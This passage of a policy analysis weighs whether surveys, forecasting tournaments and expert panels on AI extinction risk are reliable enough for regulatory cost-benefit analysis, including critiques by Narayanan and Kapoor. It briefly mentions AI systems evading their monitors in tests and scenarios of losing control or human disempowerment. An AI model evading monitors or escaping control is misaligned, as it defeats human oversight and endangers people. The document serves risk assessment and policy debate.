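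Other published figures look more alarming because they count smaller disasters as catastrophes. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, a catastrophic outcome meant more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. The agency also could not combine the 18 risks into one probability, because a single disaster could belong to several categories. Calculating the chance of at least one as 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent, would assume that the risks were independent and that each had a probability of 10 percent.

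### RAND's assessment

In RAND's assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues reviewed how AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, the breakdown of government and infrastructure, and the disempowerment of humanity. They did not survey anyone about the probability of an AI catastrophe. They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole had risen in recent years and would probably rise further over the next decade. An agency could cite that trend, but it could not multiply it by $100 trillion to estimate a rule's benefits.

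Not all RAND researchers are as concerned as the survey respondents. One wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom.

The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Source | Respondents | Response | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 15% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
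| Researcher survey, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | 10% | Same | None | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 30 AI experts | Recruited volunteers | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Recruited volunteers | Same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Standing panel of experts | Not in the published summary | Same | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
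| RAND, 2024 | None | None | Global catastrophe or extinction | No single date | No probability |

### How the sources score

The next table marks each source against six requirements from OMB's guidelines, the drinking-water principles and the Peer Review Bulletin. The marks for the researcher surveys apply mainly to the 2023 round, and those for the 2026 panel to the Institute's published summary.

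| Requirement | Researcher surveys | Tournament | 2026 panel | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Reproducible aggregation | Met | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Stability across panels and wordings | Partly met | Not met | Partly met | Not met |
| Stated bounds | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Contrary evidence | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
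| Independent review | Partly met | Partly met | Not met | Partly met |

**Data access.** Outsiders can get the 2023 survey's questions and anonymized answers, and AI Impacts released the analysis code in December 2024. An agency that preferred the newer round would need the same files for it. The tournament's report gives the forecasts and a detailed account of the forecasters' reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are harsh critics of such forecasts, call the report a good example of transparency. For the 2026 panel, the Institute provides the question details and an analysis of the reasons, but its summary does not state how many experts answered the catastrophe question. RAND's readers can follow its sources but have no dataset to reanalyze.

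**Reproducible aggregation.** Anyone with the individual answers can recalculate the medians from the surveys and the tournament. The panel scores lower because its summary gives a median for each scenario but no accepted way to combine the medians. RAND has no formula for deriving its conclusion from the literature.

**Stability.** The researcher surveys gave medians of 5 or 10 percent across three wordings and two years. That is fairly stable for this subject, but using 10 percent instead of 5 would double a rule's estimated benefits. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher median, between 40 and 60 percent, for a similar question put to the audience at a Harvard event. The audience had chosen to attend, so this is weak evidence about researchers, but it shows how much the estimate depends on who is asked.

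The tournament fails this requirement because its two groups differed about sixfold on catastrophe and eightfold on extinction. In 2026, four years later, a different panel gave figures of 2 and 10 percent, which are at least in the same range as the tournament's. But the Institute would have to ask the question again to show that these figures are stable. RAND did not test its conclusion with a second panel or method.

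**Stated bounds.** The surveys and the tournament have published quartiles. In the tournament, for example, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction between 0.25 and 12 percent. These ranges show how much people disagree, but not how unsure each person is, which can matter as much. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. The 2026 summary gives no spread for its catastrophe medians, and its 2 and 10 percent are answers to two different questions, so they cannot serve as the ends of a range. RAND's "deeply uncertain" sets no bounds.

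**Contrary evidence.** The tournament best meets this standard because participants had to answer people who disagreed with them, and its report includes arguments from both sides. Grace and colleagues disclose that wording affects their results, but an agency using their survey would have to add the superforecasters' lower figures and explain the difference. It should also cite a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent of whom named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can see a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more about problems she encounters every day. The 2026 summary includes optimistic and pessimistic reasons but does not reconcile its medians with other studies. RAND discusses uncertainty but does not weigh the competing estimates quantitatively.

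**Independent review.** Journals have published the 2023 survey and a paper on the tournament, and RAND reviews its own reports before release. None of these reviews included the public charge, public comment and agency response that OMB requires for a highly influential assessment. The Institute published the 2026 results directly.

RAND's low marks are not a criticism of its work. They mean only that an agency looking for a probability won't find one there.

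### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Good documentation cannot show that an estimate is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, however carefully someone collects them. They start from the principle that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and a number alone does not provide one. If someone claimed an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence.

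Insurers can justify the probability they assign to a car accident by pointing to thousands of past accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think no comparable record exists for AI. Researchers have tried comparing AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how much dust would cause agriculture to collapse. Technological progress and government decisions do not follow physical laws in this way.

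That leaves personal judgment, and the tournament's forecasts varied widely. The 75th percentile of the AI experts' estimates for extinction was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' estimates. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found speculation about persuasive machines and resources in space, but no models or special knowledge that would make one guess better than another.

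#### Whether a track record could help

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that forecasters could earn trust by predicting other events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. The first reports it exactly, and the second never reports less than 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate one-in-a-million risks for a whole career without anyone noticing.

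That number depends heavily on the setup of the example, in which only 1 percent of the events are rare enough for the two forecasters' answers to differ. A test using only rare events would give a result much faster. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If her probabilities were right, the chance of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so her probabilities are probably too high. The main obstacle is finding 300 events that resemble human extinction closely enough for the result to matter. This argument therefore also depends mostly on Narayanan and Kapoor's point about comparable cases.

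#### Whether the estimates are too high

Published estimates of AI catastrophe may be exaggerated for several reasons. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that happens, which makes it safer to guess high.

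Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but they leave those reasons out because they think the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict AI. That is a reasonable position on who should justify a policy, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. An agency that must present evidence without bias would have to consider errors in both directions. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, so some low estimates may come from people who have not considered the main arguments.

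### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that assigning probabilities to unique or rare events can be useful for policy. She adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress, and that they can complement tools such as scenario planning. The accountability argument is convincing for forecasts that someone can check within a few years, but it is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

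Katja Grace of AI Impacts makes a stronger reply in the organization's defense of its methods. She argues that every policy is a bet on the future, so a government that ignores researchers' guesses will act on somebody else's, probably without admitting it. An official who rejects the testing rule because extinction seems far-fetched has also made an estimate. But Grace agrees that the survey's forecasts are rough, and would rather they prompt more dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

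Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay questioned how they can be confident about what would raise that risk if nobody can estimate it.

Another reply is that an agency may not need an exact probability. A comment in the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus suggests working out what probability would change the decision. The hypothetical rule's benefits would equal its costs at a probability of about 4.5 percent, assuming a loss of $100 trillion and testing that removes 1 percent of the risk. Some published medians are above that figure and others are below it, although they measure different outcomes.

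The result changes under the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of ten percent of humanity. That is about 800 million people, so at $10 million a life the loss would be $8,000 trillion. Benefits would then equal costs at a probability of 0.06 percent. Even at the superforecasters' 2.13 percent, the rule's benefits would be about $23 billion a year, against costs of $600 million.

This makes the agency's task look easy, but it also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that in cost-benefit analysis, a large enough loss lets almost any guess justify almost any policy. The argument then depends on whether testing removes one-hundredth of the risk, which none of these surveys or forecasts measured.

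The estimates also don't make clear what forecasters assumed governments and companies would do to reduce the risk, which is a problem for both critics and supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that some optimistic forecasts already account for the chance that governments will ban or curb AI. If a superforecaster says 0.38 percent because she expects strict testing rules, an opponent of those rules can't use her number to show that they are unnecessary. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought that forecasters seem to imagine AI becoming more capable without becoming safer, which is unrealistic because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. An agency would learn more by asking forecasters for two probabilities, one with a proposed rule and one without it.

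Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against an agency declaring that the probability of extinction is 3 or 10 percent. Their argument that policymakers should ignore surveys of researchers altogether is less persuasive, because a survey can correct a false belief about what researchers think even if it doesn't establish the probability of extinction.

### What the track records show

Forecasters have a record on AI capabilities, and they have mostly underestimated progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and its AI experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad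 by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

The researcher surveys show a similar pattern. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years. By September 2026, people were already using AI to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

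Respondents' forecasts have also kept moving earlier. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 respondents gave this an even chance by 2061, and in the 2024 survey by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every *occupation*, the 2024 answer was 2098. If every task can be automated, presumably every occupation can be too, so the 56-year difference suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view.

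Benchmark results that exceed experts' forecasts are only limited evidence that experts also underestimate the risk of extinction. If progress is faster than experts expect, the rapid scenario in the 2026 panel's conditional forecasts deserves more weight, and the estimate for 2100 should move from 2 percent toward 10. But the benchmark results can't show whether 10 percent is right for the rapid scenario, because nobody has a record of predicting how often very capable systems kill hundreds of millions of people. Faster progress could also improve defenses, and early accidents could lead governments to act before a larger disaster.

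The record also makes it harder to choose between experts and superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more, because trained generalists have outperformed specialists in earlier research. But the AI experts were less wrong about the Olympiad. One question isn't enough to show which group is better even at predicting capabilities, let alone disasters.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve the problem either, because it helps only if careful people tend to move closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that future participants could start from the tournament's published medians. A second tournament might then produce much closer agreement without any new evidence.

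### Claims an agency could support more easily

An agency has better options than adopting a disputed probability of extinction. The most defensible is a measured capability, such as how often a particular model evades its monitors in a specified set of tests. Others can rerun the tests, and a developer that disagrees with the result can point to a specific error. However, the evasion rate does not estimate how many people an AI catastrophe would kill.

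A forecast of a smaller disaster would be closer to what the agency wants to know. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed, whereas their counterparts in 2022 had differed eightfold on the probability of extinction. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance of the smaller disaster by 2031, so the agency could start checking the forecast fairly soon. The agency would have to mention the low threshold, since one expensive software failure could meet it.

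A conditional probability is useful when people disagree about the future for different reasons. A statement such as "If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk at 10 percent by 2100; if it is slow, at 2 percent" lets readers apply their own view of progress. An official could also track how fast AI was progressing and revise the rule. The agency would have to state the condition wherever it gave the number. A press summary that mentioned only the 10 percent would present the panel's estimate for rapid progress as an unconditional forecast.

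The agency could also report the spread of opinion among the researchers who answered AI Impacts' question in December 2024: a quarter gave 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. It would then have to defend only the survey, as with its own ten experts. It should give the response rate and the full definition of the outcome in the same paragraph, so that readers don't take the 10 percent of invited researchers who responded for the whole field, or assume that disempowerment means death.

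Quoting prominent individuals would be easier but much less informative. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one-half. The interviews' organizers acknowledge that their interviewees are not a representative sample. An agency could just as easily quote Yann LeCun, who thinks the probability is effectively zero. If it quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10 percent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate," it would also have to quote his statement, reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn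 Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), that "nobody knows how to estimate it."
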